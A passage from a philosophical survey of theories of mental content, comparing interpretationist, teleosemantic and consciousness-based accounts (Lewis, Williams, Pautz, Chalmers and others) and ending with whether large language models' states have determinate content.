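Pautz again relies on naturalness to extend speakers' dispositions to cases they don't cover, as Chalmers does for concepts in general. This gives different results for "plus" and "democracy" because one simple rule fits our use of "plus" much better than its rivals, while many equally natural rules fit our use of "democracy". Some of these rules might count a country with free elections as a democracy even if it denies the vote to half its adults, others might not, and no further fact has to make one of them correct.

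This indeterminacy is much closer to vagueness than to the kind that worried Quine. The rival rules agree about clear cases, and none of them makes "democracy" refer to cherries or numbers. To get that result, an interpreter would also have to change the meanings of "vote", "law" and the more basic words they depend on, down to those for people and actions. The meaning of "democracy" is therefore only as determinate as the meanings of the most basic words, which for Pautz depend on what Karl consciously perceives.

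## Combined theories and whether their foundation must be conscious

Each theory so far has needed help from another. Causal links can't connect a thought to the number 27, and naturalness has to be balanced against use. Millikan's account of biological functions needed naturalness to exclude the quoverfly rule. Several recent theories therefore combine factors in stages, with each stage building on the one before.

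A theory built in stages needs somewhere to start. Lewis's interpreter relies on Karl's evidence, which includes what he sees, and seeing a round thing is already a state with content. Pautz calls this the source problem and divides it into three questions:

- What determines what Karl perceives?
- Which of his movements are actions? An interpreter has to find a motive when Karl reaches for a cup but not when he shivers. It would be circular to define actions as movements that his beliefs and desires cause, because the interpreter uses his actions to work out what he believes and wants.
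- What makes some beliefs and desires more reasonable for him than others?

Lewis said little about any of this. Pautz objects that Lewis's appeal to the typical causes of an experience faces the disjunction and distality problems. A version complicated enough to avoid them could hardly belong to common-sense psychology, which Lewis took to be the source of the principles of interpretation. Lewis's account of reasonable desires also looks circular, since he required Karl's desires to fit what is valuable and later explained value in terms of what people would desire to desire.

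### Functions, reasons and conventions

*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), a summary of the 2020 book of the same name, offers a theory with three layers. The lowest layer begins with devices as simple as a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms. The thermostat works properly only if each shape of the strip corresponds to a particular temperature, so the strip has the function of taking each shape at the corresponding temperature. For Williams, this is enough for the strip to represent the temperature.

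For human perception, Williams adopts Neander's theory, on which a visual state represents what it has the function of responding to. A state of the system that controls movement, by contrast, represents a hand movement if its function is to produce that movement. Williams can therefore identify Karl's actions without mentioning his beliefs or desires.

Beliefs need a different treatment. Williams imagines Sally, who believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but the wall falls. Her belief was false, but nothing in her has malfunctioned, so her belief's function cannot have been to occur only in response to what it represents. Teleosemanticists such as Papineau look for a more complicated function that would cover beliefs. Williams instead adds a second layer, a version of Lewis's interpretationism, on which Sally's inner states have whatever contents would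 make her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

Pautz's review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams* gives an example in which someone throws a rock at Sally and she steps out of its way. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and does not want it to hit her. On a perverse interpretation, she believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will make it turn round. Both interpretations give her consistent beliefs and a means to her end. But her visual state has the function of responding to approaching objects, which gives her a reason to believe that the rock is approaching, and a desire for injury is unreasonable. The perverse interpretation is therefore incorrect, because it implies that she ignores her reasons.

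Williams therefore requires the correct interpretation to make Sally responsive to reasons as well as consistent. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that this requirement is necessary. Williams introduced it to solve what he calls the bubble puzzle. People perceive and act only within a limited region, so two interpretations can match on everything inside this "bubble" and differ wildly on what lies outside it. Chalmers suggests that perception alone could solve the puzzle. Suppose Sally can see for 100 metres and her visual system has a symbol for being one metre apart. If her thoughts use the same symbol, or one that inherits its content, she can combine many such distances and think about something 200 metres away.

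*Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) answers that the symbol's function leaves its content open. A deviant relation could match being one metre apart everywhere that Sally or any of her ancestors has been, but differ from it further away. Whenever the symbol has responded to one of these relations, it has responded to the other. The quoverfly rule raised the same difficulty for Millikan. Williams excludes the deviant relation on the ground that it is more reasonable to expect distant places to resemble nearby ones.

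Reasons also explain why naturalness matters. On a permuted interpretation, Sally accounts for what she sees using properties too contrived to explain anything. Good reasoners believe the best explanation of their evidence, so an interpretation that assigns natural properties represents her as more rational. Williams can therefore answer Crazy Cate, who favoured permuted referents. Cate's rule would interpret people as worse reasoners, whereas Lewis's follows from the aim of interpreting them as good ones.

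Imogen Dickie tested this answer by imagining a world where a demon hits balls about. By chance, every red ball that Sally sees turns upwards, and she concludes that red balls always do. Redness explains nothing in this world, so it seems that interpreting her as thinking about a twisted property instead of redness would make her no less rational. Williams replies that her conclusion, though false, is still a good explanation of the evidence she has. This is plausible, but then the standard of good reasoning already favours natural properties, even where they explain nothing. Someone who doubts that naturalness matters to meaning may ask why it should matter to reasoning either.

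The top layer covers language, which Williams explains by convention and extrapolation, much as Lewis did.

None of the three layers refers to experience. But Williams takes it as a further basic fact that certain evidence justifies certain beliefs, and that certain beliefs and desires justify certain actions. Chalmers points out that a fully naturalistic account would also have to explain rationality, which is a huge task. The more pressing worry for a rival to phenomenal determinacy is that such reasons might exist only for conscious subjects, as some philosophers hold. For example, a desire for severe pain seems unreasonable because of how pain feels. Pautz notes in his review that Williams says less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief.

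The theory also does little to settle the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages. Both fit the function of the walker's visual state. Interpretation can favour rabbits only if beliefs about them explain her evidence better than beliefs about connected stages do, and this depends on how things persist over time.

### Starting from awareness

Pautz keeps interpretation and naturalness but replaces Williams's lowest layer. He compares his starting point with Bertrand Russell's 1912 theory of perception, in which someone who sees a tomato is directly aware of a sense datum, a red, round mental object. Pautz keeps the direct awareness but drops the mental object. When Karl sees a tomato, his brain makes him aware of redness and roundness, and if he hallucinates one, he is aware of the same qualities even though nothing in front of him has them.

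Pautz holds that this awareness depends on Karl's brain but is not identical with any physical relation between Karl and the qualities. He leaves open whether the dependence holds by a contingent law, as a dualist would say, or necessarily, as a physicalist might. The qualities are few and simple. Karl's experience presents colours, shapes, movements, sounds and bodily feelings, but not tomatoes, rabbits or democracies.

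This lets Pautz answer each part of the source problem. What Karl perceives depends on his awareness. His actions are whatever he experiences himself as making happen. Being aware of an apparent round thing gives him a reason to believe that there is one, and being in pain gives him a reason to want the pain to stop. Interpretation then works much as it does for Williams, until language lets Karl think about large numbers and democracy.

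Pautz accepts that determinate thought requires consciousness, but his theory differs from Horgan and Tienson's in giving naturalness a large role, and he argues separately against their special experiences of thinking. Karl's experience presents a white, furry-looking shape that moves, and a rabbit stage has such a shape too. On his theory, Karl can believe that there is a rabbit because his experience gives him reasons for beliefs that go somewhat beyond what it presents, and these reasons favour natural properties. So if naturalness cannot settle whether a system without experience is thinking about rabbits or rabbit stages, Karl's awareness of colours and shapes does not help to settle this for him either.

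Chalmers sketches a similar structure for concepts. A few basic concepts get their content from acquaintance, a direct awareness of what they stand for. These include concepts of experiences, of colours and space as they appear to us, and those expressed by "I" and "now". Logical and mathematical concepts get their content from general patterns of inference. For the remaining concepts, a person's inferences determine how she is disposed to apply them, and naturalness or facts about how she should reason determine their content where those dispositions are missing or mistaken.

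Chalmers doubts that a concept's role in reasoning could explain acquaintance, because it seems conceivable that two people could function alike while one experiences red where the other experiences green. He is inclined to trace acquaintance to a basic relation of awareness that is part of consciousness. He acknowledges that this comes close to treating the most basic cases of reference as unexplained, and that his sketch needs "an enormous amount of work".

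The same structure could have an unconscious foundation. In his discussion of Williams, Chalmers suggests that if functions can fix the content of perception, they can also fix the content of concepts such as *red* and *one metre apart*. Consciousness is therefore necessary only if functions cannot give perception its content, and Pautz has invented several cases to show that they cannot.

### Two planets

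On black-and-white earth, every object is black or white on the outside and contains a smaller object that nobody can reach. Black objects contain red ones, and white objects contain green ones. A fast chemical process links the inner colour to the outer colour, so each inner colour always occurs with the same outer colour. Karl's species evolved there, and Karl is looking at a black object. Pautz asks whether his experience is like our experience of black or of red.

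The example is an argument against a particular theory of experience, which Dretske and Tye defend. It relies on the following premises:

1. What an experience is like is a matter of which properties it represents.
2. An experience represents the properties that the brain state behind it tracks in the right way.
3. On this planet, nothing about tracking favours black over red. We could say that Karl's visual system tracks the surface. We could also say that it tracks the inner object by means of the surface, just as ours tracks objects by means of light.
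4. There must be a fact about whether Karl's experience is blackish or reddish.

The first three premises imply that there is no such fact, which contradicts the fourth. Pautz rejects the second.

The fourth premise is hard to deny. An experience might be on the border between red and orange, but it is difficult to imagine one that is indeterminate between being like seeing black and being like seeing red.

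A defender of functions could instead reject the third premise. The case resembles Schulte's example of the toads and the potassium. He prefers the more immediate of two equally natural causes, which here would be the black surface. On Neander's account, the content might be the inner colour if seeing the surface had helped Karl's ancestors only because it helped them find red things.

Pautz replies that any such rule would be arbitrary. There may well be one tracking relation that Karl bears only to the black surface, and a slightly different one that he bears only to the red interior. But if he is aware of the black and not of the red, his relations to the two colours differ massively. If tracking caused awareness, a small difference in tracking could explain this large difference, just as one more degree can make water boil. The theory cannot use this explanation, because it identifies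 awareness with a certain kind of tracking.

On the second planet, middle earth, two histories conflict. Harry comes from Earth, where a certain brain state has the function of responding to the blue of the sky. His partner comes from a planet with a yellow sky, where the same brain state has the function of responding to yellow. They meet on middle earth and have a child, who has no eyes but a complete visual cortex. One day the child goes into this brain state and hallucinates a colour.

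If the colour the child experiences depends on the function of the state, there is no clear answer about whether it is blue or yellow, because the child inherited the state from both populations. Preferring the more immediate cause does not help, since the two skies belong to different causal chains. If the mixed ancestry leaves the state with no function, the theory implies that the child experiences no colour at all.

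Williams can answer both planet cases by rejecting the first premise. He admits he has no theory of what makes experiences feel as they do, but mentions two he could adopt. An "external representationalist" agrees with Dretske and Tye, and so has to answer Pautz's argument directly. A "sensationalist" holds that what an experience is like depends on the brain alone and does not determine what the experience represents. On the second view, the child has a definite experience of colour, and only the content of that experience is indeterminate.

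Pautz thinks Williams cannot easily separate the two, because a person's evidence seems inseparable from what her experience is like. If the content of Karl's experience is indeterminate between black and red, so are his reason for belief and the belief that the best interpretation assigns to him. But an indeterminate belief is not incoherent in the way that an indeterminate experience seems to be. On a planet where nobody has met a black surface without a red interior, it would not be very surprising if nothing settled which of the two colours people had beliefs about.

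### A brain in empty space

Suppose a brain forms by chance in empty space and goes through all the same states as Karl's, including those he has when he sees a tomato. It has no ancestors, no body and no surroundings for its states to track. Pautz argues that it would still have an experience of something red and round, and falsely believe that such a thing was there.

The argument depends on three claims, which Williams sets out for a chance duplicate of Sally:

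1. Physical duplicates have experiences with the same felt character.
2. Experiences with the same felt character share a content.
3. An experience with that content gives the subject a reason to believe it.

Pautz supports the first claim with research on the senses and the brain, which he takes to show that the pains, smells and colours we experience depend on internal processing. Two people's senses might have the function of responding to the same chemicals and surfaces, yet process them so differently that their experiences differ. This is evidence against theories on which felt character depends only on what the senses track. The research does not support the second claim, since a brain could fix what an experience is like without making it represent anything. In his symposium paper on Williams's book, Pautz (2021) bases the second claim on reflection on experience and says philosophers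 generally accept it.

For the sake of argument, Williams grants the first claim and denies the other two. Like Alvin Plantinga, he thinks reasons for belief arise only in a cognitive system that is working properly and has the purpose of producing true beliefs. Since nothing in Swampman, the chance duplicate, has a purpose, its experiences give it no reasons. Williams admits that he resists attributing content to Swampman "only with effort". But he is equally tempted to think that something red is *supposed* to cause its reddish experience, which cannot be right if its states have no functions. He sees the two temptations as a single mistake, so rejecting both counts against his view no more than rejecting one would. This will not persuade someone who was already sure that Swampman could think.

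Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, argues directly against the second claim. He holds that having an experience is a concrete event with causes and effects, while representing something is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition or a property that need not belong to anything. Relations to abstract things do not cause anything, so he concludes that having an experience cannot be the same as representing something.

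Pautz replies that a property can have effects if it depends on physical properties in the right way, as many philosophers think mental properties do. He also denies that representing something as round involves a relation to an abstract object. Papineau answers that no cause science has discovered is a relation to an abstract thing. Physicists describe a length by a number, for example, but the length has the effects, not the number. He also doubts that anything could count as representation if it did not determine a proposition, a property or something similar. The argument depends on this account of representation, which a philosopher who takes awareness as basic need not accept.

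Pautz argues from the experience of a round orange moving to the right. He thinks nobody could say what this experience is without mentioning roundness and movement to the right, just as nobody could describe the Japanese flag without mentioning a circle. Since the relevant brain activity is not round, he concludes that the experience must represent roundness. Papineau accepts that Pautz's view fits common sense, but he distrusts common sense on this question. If a box looks further away than an orange, few people would say that the part of their experience corresponding to the box is itself further away. Pautz can agree, because he claims only that experience represents such relations. Papineau objects that Pautz does not explain how it does so. He grants that the view is coherent but calls it "explanatorily empty" and this kind of representation "a kind of magic".

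Angela Mendelovici agrees with Papineau that experience does not by its nature represent things in the outside world. But she thinks it has another kind of content, and she argues for this by imagining a brain in a vat connected to a computer. When the brain has an experience of a yellow ball, the computer is normally in its "yellow ball" state. A tracking theory therefore implies that the experience represents this state of the computer, and that the brain is usually right. The brain may even be right when it thinks it is not in a vat, because the computer's simulated world contains no vat with this brain in it. Yet the brain is surely wrong about something, because reality does not match how things seem to it.

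Papineau shares this intuition but cannot find an account of "matching" that supports Mendelovici's conclusion. If matching means resemblance, nothing in the outside world resembles an experience in the required way. If an experience matches reality whenever something has the power to produce it, the brain is right again, because the computer has that power. He adds that tracking theories can explain the brain's mistake in various ways, but does not say here which he prefers. His criticism shows that Mendelovici has not yet explained the second kind of content, but anyone who shares the intuition still has a reason to look for it.

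Like Williams, Papineau concludes that the isolated brain's states represent nothing, though they may feel like Karl's and interact in the same way.

### A robot that functions like Karl

Pautz's robot behaves like Karl before he learned a language, but it is not aware of any qualities. Pautz argues that many interpretations of its "perceptions", "beliefs" and "desires" would then be equally good. Karl's experiences exclude perverse interpretations by giving him evidence. The robot has no experiences and therefore no evidence, so a principle of interpreting it as responding reasonably to its evidence cannot exclude them.

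Williams denies the last step's assumption that only experience can be evidence. If the robot has an inner state whose function is to respond to approaching objects, the state represents that something is approaching. When someone throws a rock, that state gives the robot the same reason Sally had to believe that a rock is coming. Plantinga's account of reasons requires a system to have the right purpose, but not to be conscious. The robot case therefore supports Pautz only if we already accept that unconscious functions leave perceptual content open, or that unconscious systems have no reasons. He argues for the first claim with the two planets, so the robot adds little to that argument.

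Pautz also argues that an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a zombie could not deduce that it had determinate beliefs, and takes this as some evidence that it has none. This argument is open to the same objection as the one about the Martian.

How the robot works inside also matters. Ned Block imagined a machine, called Blockhead, that produces humanlike behaviour by looking up each response in a huge table. Nearly everyone agrees that it has no beliefs. Pautz can attribute this to its lack of experiences or evidence. Williams attributes it to the machine's inner organisation, since Blockhead has no separate states that could play the roles of Sally's beliefs. He originally required every believer to have a distinct inner state for each belief.

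Pautz objected that a creature whose brain was a single interconnected network might have experiences and beliefs without meeting this requirement. Williams then withdrew it, and now says that we should interpret each creature in a way that suits its kind of inner structure, which might resemble a language, a map or something else. Blockhead still does not share Sally's beliefs, because the interpretations suited to Sally do not apply to a lookup table. Nor would a conscious creature that had all of Sally's experiences but whose behaviour came from a lookup table, which Williams thinks would be "as dumb as a toaster". If he is right, experience together with suitable behaviour is not enough for rich beliefs.

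### From invented cases to ordinary ones

Pautz uses the two planets to refute a theory of what experience is. If having a reddish experience *is* tracking red in a certain way, the two must go together in every possible situation, so a single counterexample is enough, however far-fetched. But we cannot infer from such a case that tracking relations leave the content of ordinary human perception indeterminate.

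On Earth, surface colours often differ from the colours inside. Red apples have white flesh, and people can paint a door without changing the wood. So even if nothing settles which of two similar tracking relations counts as representation, both may link perception to the apple's surface. The theory can then leave open which relation counts and still give human perception a definite content. The conflict on middle earth does not arise for human beings either, because they did not inherit their colour vision from two populations with different skies.

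Ordinary perception also has competing candidates for what it represents. When the walker sees an apple, her brain responds to the light and to a pattern on her retina as well as to the fruit, though constancy mechanisms help to exclude the light and the pattern. Ripeness is harder to exclude, because red skin is often a sign of it. If colour vision helped our ancestors because it led them to ripe fruit, a visual state might represent that the apple is red or that it is ripe. This is the same problem as the frog's fly, and it closely resembles the case of black-and-white earth.

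If Williams is a sensationalist, he can accept some indeterminacy in what this visual state represents and still hold that the walker's experience of red is fully definite. Her belief need not be as indeterminate as the visual state. She can learn that some red apples are sour and some ripe ones are green, and she can choose a red one for a painting without caring how it tastes. Much of this behaviour would be unreasonable if we interpreted her beliefs without distinguishing red from ripe.

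## Whether an appeal to consciousness explains more than its rivals do

Philosophers who argue by elimination for phenomenal determinacy expect each rival theory to explain what makes "plus" stand for addition and not quaddition, so their own theory has to explain this too. Suppose the woman who answers 125 has an experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125, and nobody could have this experience while thinking about quaddition. Her thought then has a definite content, but we still want to know why she has this experience rather than an experience of thinking about quaddition.

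### From brain activity to addition

The woman's dispositions to use "plus" cannot explain this if, as defenders hold, they fit both functions. Saying that her experience consists in dispositions or tracking relations does not help either. Kriegel favours a view of this kind, but Pautz points out that it leaves him with the same facts to work with as Fodor and Lewis. If those facts do not single out addition, adding that some of them have a felt character does not change that.

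A person's experience of thinking about addition may be a pattern of activity in her brain. Pautz objects that the experience is by its nature about addition, whereas a complete description of a brain state would mention types of neuron and the timing and strength of their firing, but no numbers. A physicalist can reply that a complete description in one vocabulary may not reveal everything essential to the thing described. But the physicalist must then explain what connects this pattern of firing with addition, which is what causal and functional theories were said to be unable to explain.

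Pautz concludes that defenders of the appeal to consciousness need basic laws. One such law might be that anyone whose brain is in a certain state has the experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125. Neither a dualist nor a physicalist could derive this law from anything more basic.

Pautz objects that there would be a huge number of these laws, since people can think about so many things, such as sums, friends and democracy. The laws would also be arbitrary, because no pattern of neural firing seems better suited to addition than to quaddition. And they would not explain why some thoughts are more precise than others. Goff suggested to Pautz that some brain states produce experiences with determinate contents, while others produce experiences with indeterminate contents. Pautz finds this unsatisfying, because his own account uses naturalness to explain why "plus" is more precise than "democracy".

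Defenders could shorten the list by positing laws for concepts instead of whole thoughts. The experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 would then combine simpler experiences, and the experience for "plus" could also occur in thoughts about other sums. This would reduce the number of laws but not their arbitrariness, because the law for "plus" would still pair a pattern of firing with addition for no further reason.

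Pautz's own theory needs basic laws too, since he thinks that nothing explains why brain states produce experiences of colour or pain. He hopes that these connections are systematic enough for a few laws to cover them. Anyone who believes in special experiences of thinking will need further laws for those, whether or not the experiences fix content. Pautz can avoid these further laws only because he doubts that such experiences exist.

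Pitt recommends agnosticism about how the brain produces experience. Signals from the eye and the ear are the same kind of electrical event, and nobody knows why they lead to experiences of colour in one part of the brain and of sound in another. There may be an explanation nobody has thought of, in which case the laws linking brain events to experience are not basic. This is a fair reason not to reject phenomenal determinacy just because its defenders cannot yet explain the connection. But those defenders then cannot reject causal theories just because causal theorists have not yet explained how causes make a thought about addition.

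### The rock and the red cube

Pautz also asks how experiences of thinking relate to the rest of a person's mental life. People who think about sums can usually count, draw inferences and recognise small groups of things. Many philosophers accept holism, the view that nobody could think about sums without some abilities or experiences of this kind. Pautz argues that defenders of phenomenal determinacy face a problem whether they accept holism or reject it.

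If they reject it, any experience of thinking could occur alongside any other experiences and behaviour. Imagine that Karl, who has no language, sees a rock flying at his head. He has an experience of judging that something is coming towards him, and he moves away. Later someone throws another rock. Karl has the same visual experience, feels the same fear and moves in the same way, but this time he has an experience of judging that there is nothing in front of him except a giant stationary red cube. If this experience fixes what he thinks, he is judging that there is a red cube there while he dodges a rock. He might not notice the difference, since experiences of thinking are subtle enough for philosophers to doubt that they exist.

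In a similar example from Pautz, a hunter called Elmer has his experience of thinking about rabbits swapped with his experience of thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and nothing else changes. He still attends to the whole animal and insists that he means the rabbit, but phenomenal determinacy implies that he is thinking about a part.

Goff accepts that such cases are possible. He thinks they seem impossible only because the laws of nature exclude them and they are hard to imagine. Pautz replies that we could say the same about round squares. This comparison is unfair, because a round square is a contradiction, and Karl's case is contradictory only if holism is true. Pautz's objection about knowledge is better. If an experience with quaddition built in could replace the woman's usual one without affecting anything else, it is unclear how she can tell which one she is having. Pitt would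 say that introspection reveals the content directly. Karl might then notice that he was thinking about a cube, unless something had also scrambled his judgements about his own thoughts.

Kriegel also accepts that these cases are possible, but suggests that in another sense Karl does believe that a rock is coming. In this sense, Karl believes whatever makes the best sense of his experiences and actions. Pautz still finds it impossible for a thought to appear without leaving any trace on the rest of Karl's mind. Kriegel's suggestion also weakens the argument for phenomenal determinacy. If Karl's visual experience and behaviour are enough to give him a definite belief about the rock, that belief does not need a special experience of thinking.

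Goff and Kriegel even allow that a brain could have the experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 and never have any other experience. Pautz replies that the brain would need concepts of numbers, and that nobody can have those without being able to experience groups of things, such as two marbles or three musical notes. Kriegel prefers a case in which the brain had such experiences in the past, but rejecting holism commits Kriegel to allowing the more extreme case as well. A defender could deny that concepts of numbers require any sensory ability. It would then be hard to say what, other than a law, makes this isolated experience a thought about addition.

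Michelle Montague and Charles Siewert, like Horgan and Tienson, accept holism. They think experiences of thinking are distinct from perceptions and dispositions but cannot occur without suitable ones. On this view, Karl could not judge that there was only a red cube in front of him if everything else about him suited a rock.

Pautz objects that nothing explains these necessary connections. An experience of red does not require any particular disposition to act or infer, so it is puzzling that an experience of thinking should require one. Thinking about a sum is also nothing like seeing marbles, and we do not usually expect one kind of experience to require the capacity for a very different kind. Pautz adds that some thoughts seem to require language. If the thought that 68 plus 57 is 125 is just an experience, a neuroscientist should be able to produce it in Karl before Karl has learned any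 words.

Pautz considers a comparison with physics that could help Montague and Siewert. Chris Swoyer holds that properties such as mass and charge are more than dispositions, but are necessarily connected with how things that have them behave. Experiences of thinking might be similarly connected with perception and action. Pautz replies that physical laws can state precisely what charge does, whereas it is vague which images and dispositions must accompany the thought that there is a picture on the wall behind one. He also argues that calling these connections part of the experience's essence does not explain them.

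Interpretationism easily explains why nobody can believe that a rock is coming without suitable experiences and dispositions, since it holds that the belief consists partly in having them. Theories that assign content to separate mental symbols explain this less well. Pautz imagines Karl happily eating vanilla ice cream. For ten seconds, the symbols in his brain that guide this behaviour change places with ones that mean that the ice cream tastes disgusting and that he will have it in his mouth. If symbols keep their usual contents, as Fodor's approach seems to imply, Karl briefly believes that the ice cream is disgusting and wants it anyway. The difficulty therefore arises for any theory on which a thought can keep its content while its connections with everything else change, whatever fixes that content.

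### Why this experience is about this thing

Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, raises a problem that would remain even if we knew how the brain produces experience. When Jane rests her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall, we can ask what makes her experience represent anything, and what makes it represent the boulder rather than the waterfall. Ott allows that felt character may answer the first question, but argues that defenders of phenomenal intentionality have not answered the second.

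Defenders of phenomenal intentionality cannot say that an experience represents a boulder because the boulder caused it, since they hold that a brain in a vat could have an experience with the same content. Ott infers that the connection must depend only on what the experience and the boulder are like in themselves, and he thinks only resemblance could explain it. An experience would then represent a cube by being in some way cubical itself. Ott defends this proposal, but invites readers who find it absurd to treat it as a reason to reject the whole approach.

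One objection to the proposal is that everything resembles everything else. Satosi Watanabe argued that if we measure similarity by counting shared predicates, any two things are equally similar. Suppose there are two cubes and a sphere, and a predicate for every possible group of them. The two cubes share two predicates, one for their pair and one for all three objects. But the first cube and the sphere also share two, for the same reason. Ott answers that only genuine properties count, and that the ones we attend to count for more. This appeal to genuine properties is very close to Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural ones. A theory that uses resemblance to explain how experience represents may therefore need naturalness too.

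Ott is discussing perception, and the proposal is much less promising for Quine's and Kripke's examples. A rabbit stage has the same shape as a rabbit, and it is hard to see what an experience could have in common with addition but not with quaddition.

Pitt thinks there is nothing to explain about how an experience of thinking picks out things in the world. Pitt's answer is "It just does", and Pitt compares the question with asking how pain can hurt. Physicists also accept some facts about elementary particles as basic. But saying that pain hurts only describes the pain, whereas saying that a thought is about liquids connects it with something outside the mind. Pitt accepts that the thought and the liquids are distinct, since a mind does not become liquid when it thinks about liquids. Even if it is a basic fact that experiences of thinking are about something, we can still ask why a particular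 experience is about liquids.

### Which assumption is the least arbitrary?

Horgan and Graham object that if naturalness helps to fix content, this is a further brute fact. Pautz replies that we already believe addition is more natural than quaddition. That is true, but it does not explain why the difference in naturalness should affect what anyone means. Pautz answers on Lewis's behalf that reference *is* a relation involving naturalness, and that identities do not need explanations.

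But a tracking theorist can also say that representation just is one tracking relation rather than a very similar one, and Pautz rejects that kind of identity as arbitrary when it concerns conscious awareness. Even if identities have no explanation, we need a reason to accept one over its rivals. We accept that water is H₂O because this explains how water behaves. Williams has a comparable reason for using naturalness, since good reasoning about things like unexamined emeralds already depends on it, while Crazy Cate's rule has no such independent use.

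This advantage depends on having a general account of naturalness. If we must accept as separate basic facts that addition is more natural than quaddition, that rabbits are more natural than rabbit stages, and so on, the list may be nearly as long as the list of laws about experience. The list of naturalness facts would still be more useful, because the same ranking would apply to every thinker, while a law that pairs a human brain state with addition would not apply to a creature with a different kind of brain. The ranking would also guide predictions about emeralds.

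A tracking theorist has to choose only one relation for all creatures and contents. The choice would be less arbitrary if that relation explained learning or successful action better than similar relations do. The theorist can also leave the choice open where similar relations give nearly the same contents. But no tracking relation can select addition over quaddition by itself, because neither function causes anything.

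The laws of experience would be less arbitrary if they followed from a general principle. For example, a brain state might always produce an experience whose content is the most natural one that fits the state's role in perception, reasoning and action. This would explain why the woman's experience is about addition. But naturalness would then determine the content, and a rival theorist could apply the same principle to a state that produced no experience. If we instead accept a separate basic law for each thought, we could also accept laws that pair brain states with contents directly, without any experience.

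Defenders can reply that we have evidence for their laws because we are directly aware of experiences that are about things. When we read "democracy is in trouble", we seem to grasp its meaning in a flash. Pautz compares this with entering a room and seeing some friends. Who they are seems to be part of the experience, but someone could have the same experience, including the sense of familiarity, without knowing who they were. We overlook this because we normally recall who our friends are so easily, just as we can easily explain what familiar words mean. A defender may deny that the two cases are alike, but if Pautz's explanation is right, the feeling of grasping a meaning in a flash gives us no reason to accept the extra laws.

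## What a successful rival would imply for unconscious systems

Suppose that causes, functions and naturalness together give human thoughts their ordinary contents, whether or not the thinker is conscious. The argument for phenomenal determinacy then loses its second premise, and a system's lack of experience no longer shows that its content is indeterminate. It follows only that an unconscious system has determinate content if it meets a condition that is sufficient for such content and can be met without consciousness.

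Pautz uses naturalness to explain why "plus" means addition, but only for a subject who is already aware of colours and shapes. Even if his theory is right, it would not show that naturalness is enough to give an unconscious system content.

We would also have to check whether a particular system meets *C*. A thermostat might meet it for temperatures and nothing else. A system that does not meet *C* could still have determinate content for some other reason, unless *C* is necessary as well as sufficient. If *C* does not settle whether people think about enduring rabbits or connected rabbit stages, it will not settle this for unconscious systems either.

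A zombie with the walker's history and surroundings would meet every condition that does not mention experience. Large language models are a harder test because they share so little with the walker. Each is a network of simple computing units trained on text. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From these vectors it calculates the probability of each possible next token. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Assume for the sake of argument that such a model has no experiences.

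### What an interpreter could say about a language model

Lewis's constraint on thought applies to subjects with beliefs and desires, so we first need to know whether a language model has any. Goldstein and Levinstein divide this question into one about the model's internal representations and one about its dispositions to act, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

Suppose a language model answers a question with "Rabbits eat clover". One interpreter could say that the model believes rabbits eat clover and wants to inform the user. Another could say that it believes these words are likely to come next and wants to produce likely words. Rabbits may be more natural than patterns in text, but the second interpretation stays closer to the model's only evidence, text. A third interpreter could deny that the model has any beliefs.

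An interpreter has more evidence about a model's desires when the model operates other software. If the model searches several folders for a file and stops when it finds it, a desire to find the file explains this better than a desire to produce likely words. Lewis's method still requires the interpreter to know what counts as the model's evidence and which of its outputs are actions. J. Robert G. Williams used functions to settle these questions for people, so to apply his theory to a model we must also ask whether the model's states have functions.

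### Links to the world through human writing

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes a causal chain from the world to a text-only model. Things in the world shape what people do, this shapes what they write, and their writing shapes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This chain is longer than one in which a rabbit reflects light into a camera, which a text-only model doesn't have.

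In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), first circulated in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a causal chain running through other people can be enough for the causal part of a theory of content. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. On this argument, a language model is one more link in the same chain. In a later blog post, they concede that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from the biological case. People who learn about uranium from books have also seen and handled many other things.

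Dretske's definition of information requires certainty, which makes it hard to satisfy with text. The word "rabbit" in a prompt does not make it certain that a rabbit is anywhere near the person who typed it. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that people often talk about absent, past, possible and fictional things, so a word can occur without its referent. A weaker definition, which requires only a change in probability, is easier to satisfy, but it lets a state carry information about many things at once.

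Fodor's theory seems to wrongly imply that a state that becomes active when the model processes the word "rabbit" represents the word rather than rabbits. Rabbits activate the state only by causing people to type the word, so they could no longer activate it if the word stopped doing so. But the word would still activate the state if rabbits stopped causing people to type it. Rabbits' effect on the state therefore depends on the word's effect, and not the reverse, so the state meets Fodor's conditions for representing the word. The model would never have acquired the state if nobody had written about rabbits, but Fodor's third condition excludes facts about how a thinker learned something.

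Other causal theories rely mainly on history. Rhee reports Steffen Koch's argument that a model's use of a name can inherit its referent from the training text, much as a student's use of "Napoleon" inherits its referent from a teacher's. This could explain what the model's words refer to, but it would not show that a state inside the model represents Napoleon, since a printing press also passes on names without representing what they name.

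### Training as a source of functions

Teleosemantics allows functions to come from processes other than evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an item's function as what it was selected to do by natural selection "or some other similar process", and training a model may be such a process. The vector grounding problem is whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world without depending on how people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so.

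Training on text poses a difficulty because it rewards predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is a model's immediate function, and that text alone determines whether the model performs it. But they offer two arguments that a model can also acquire functions that depend on the world.

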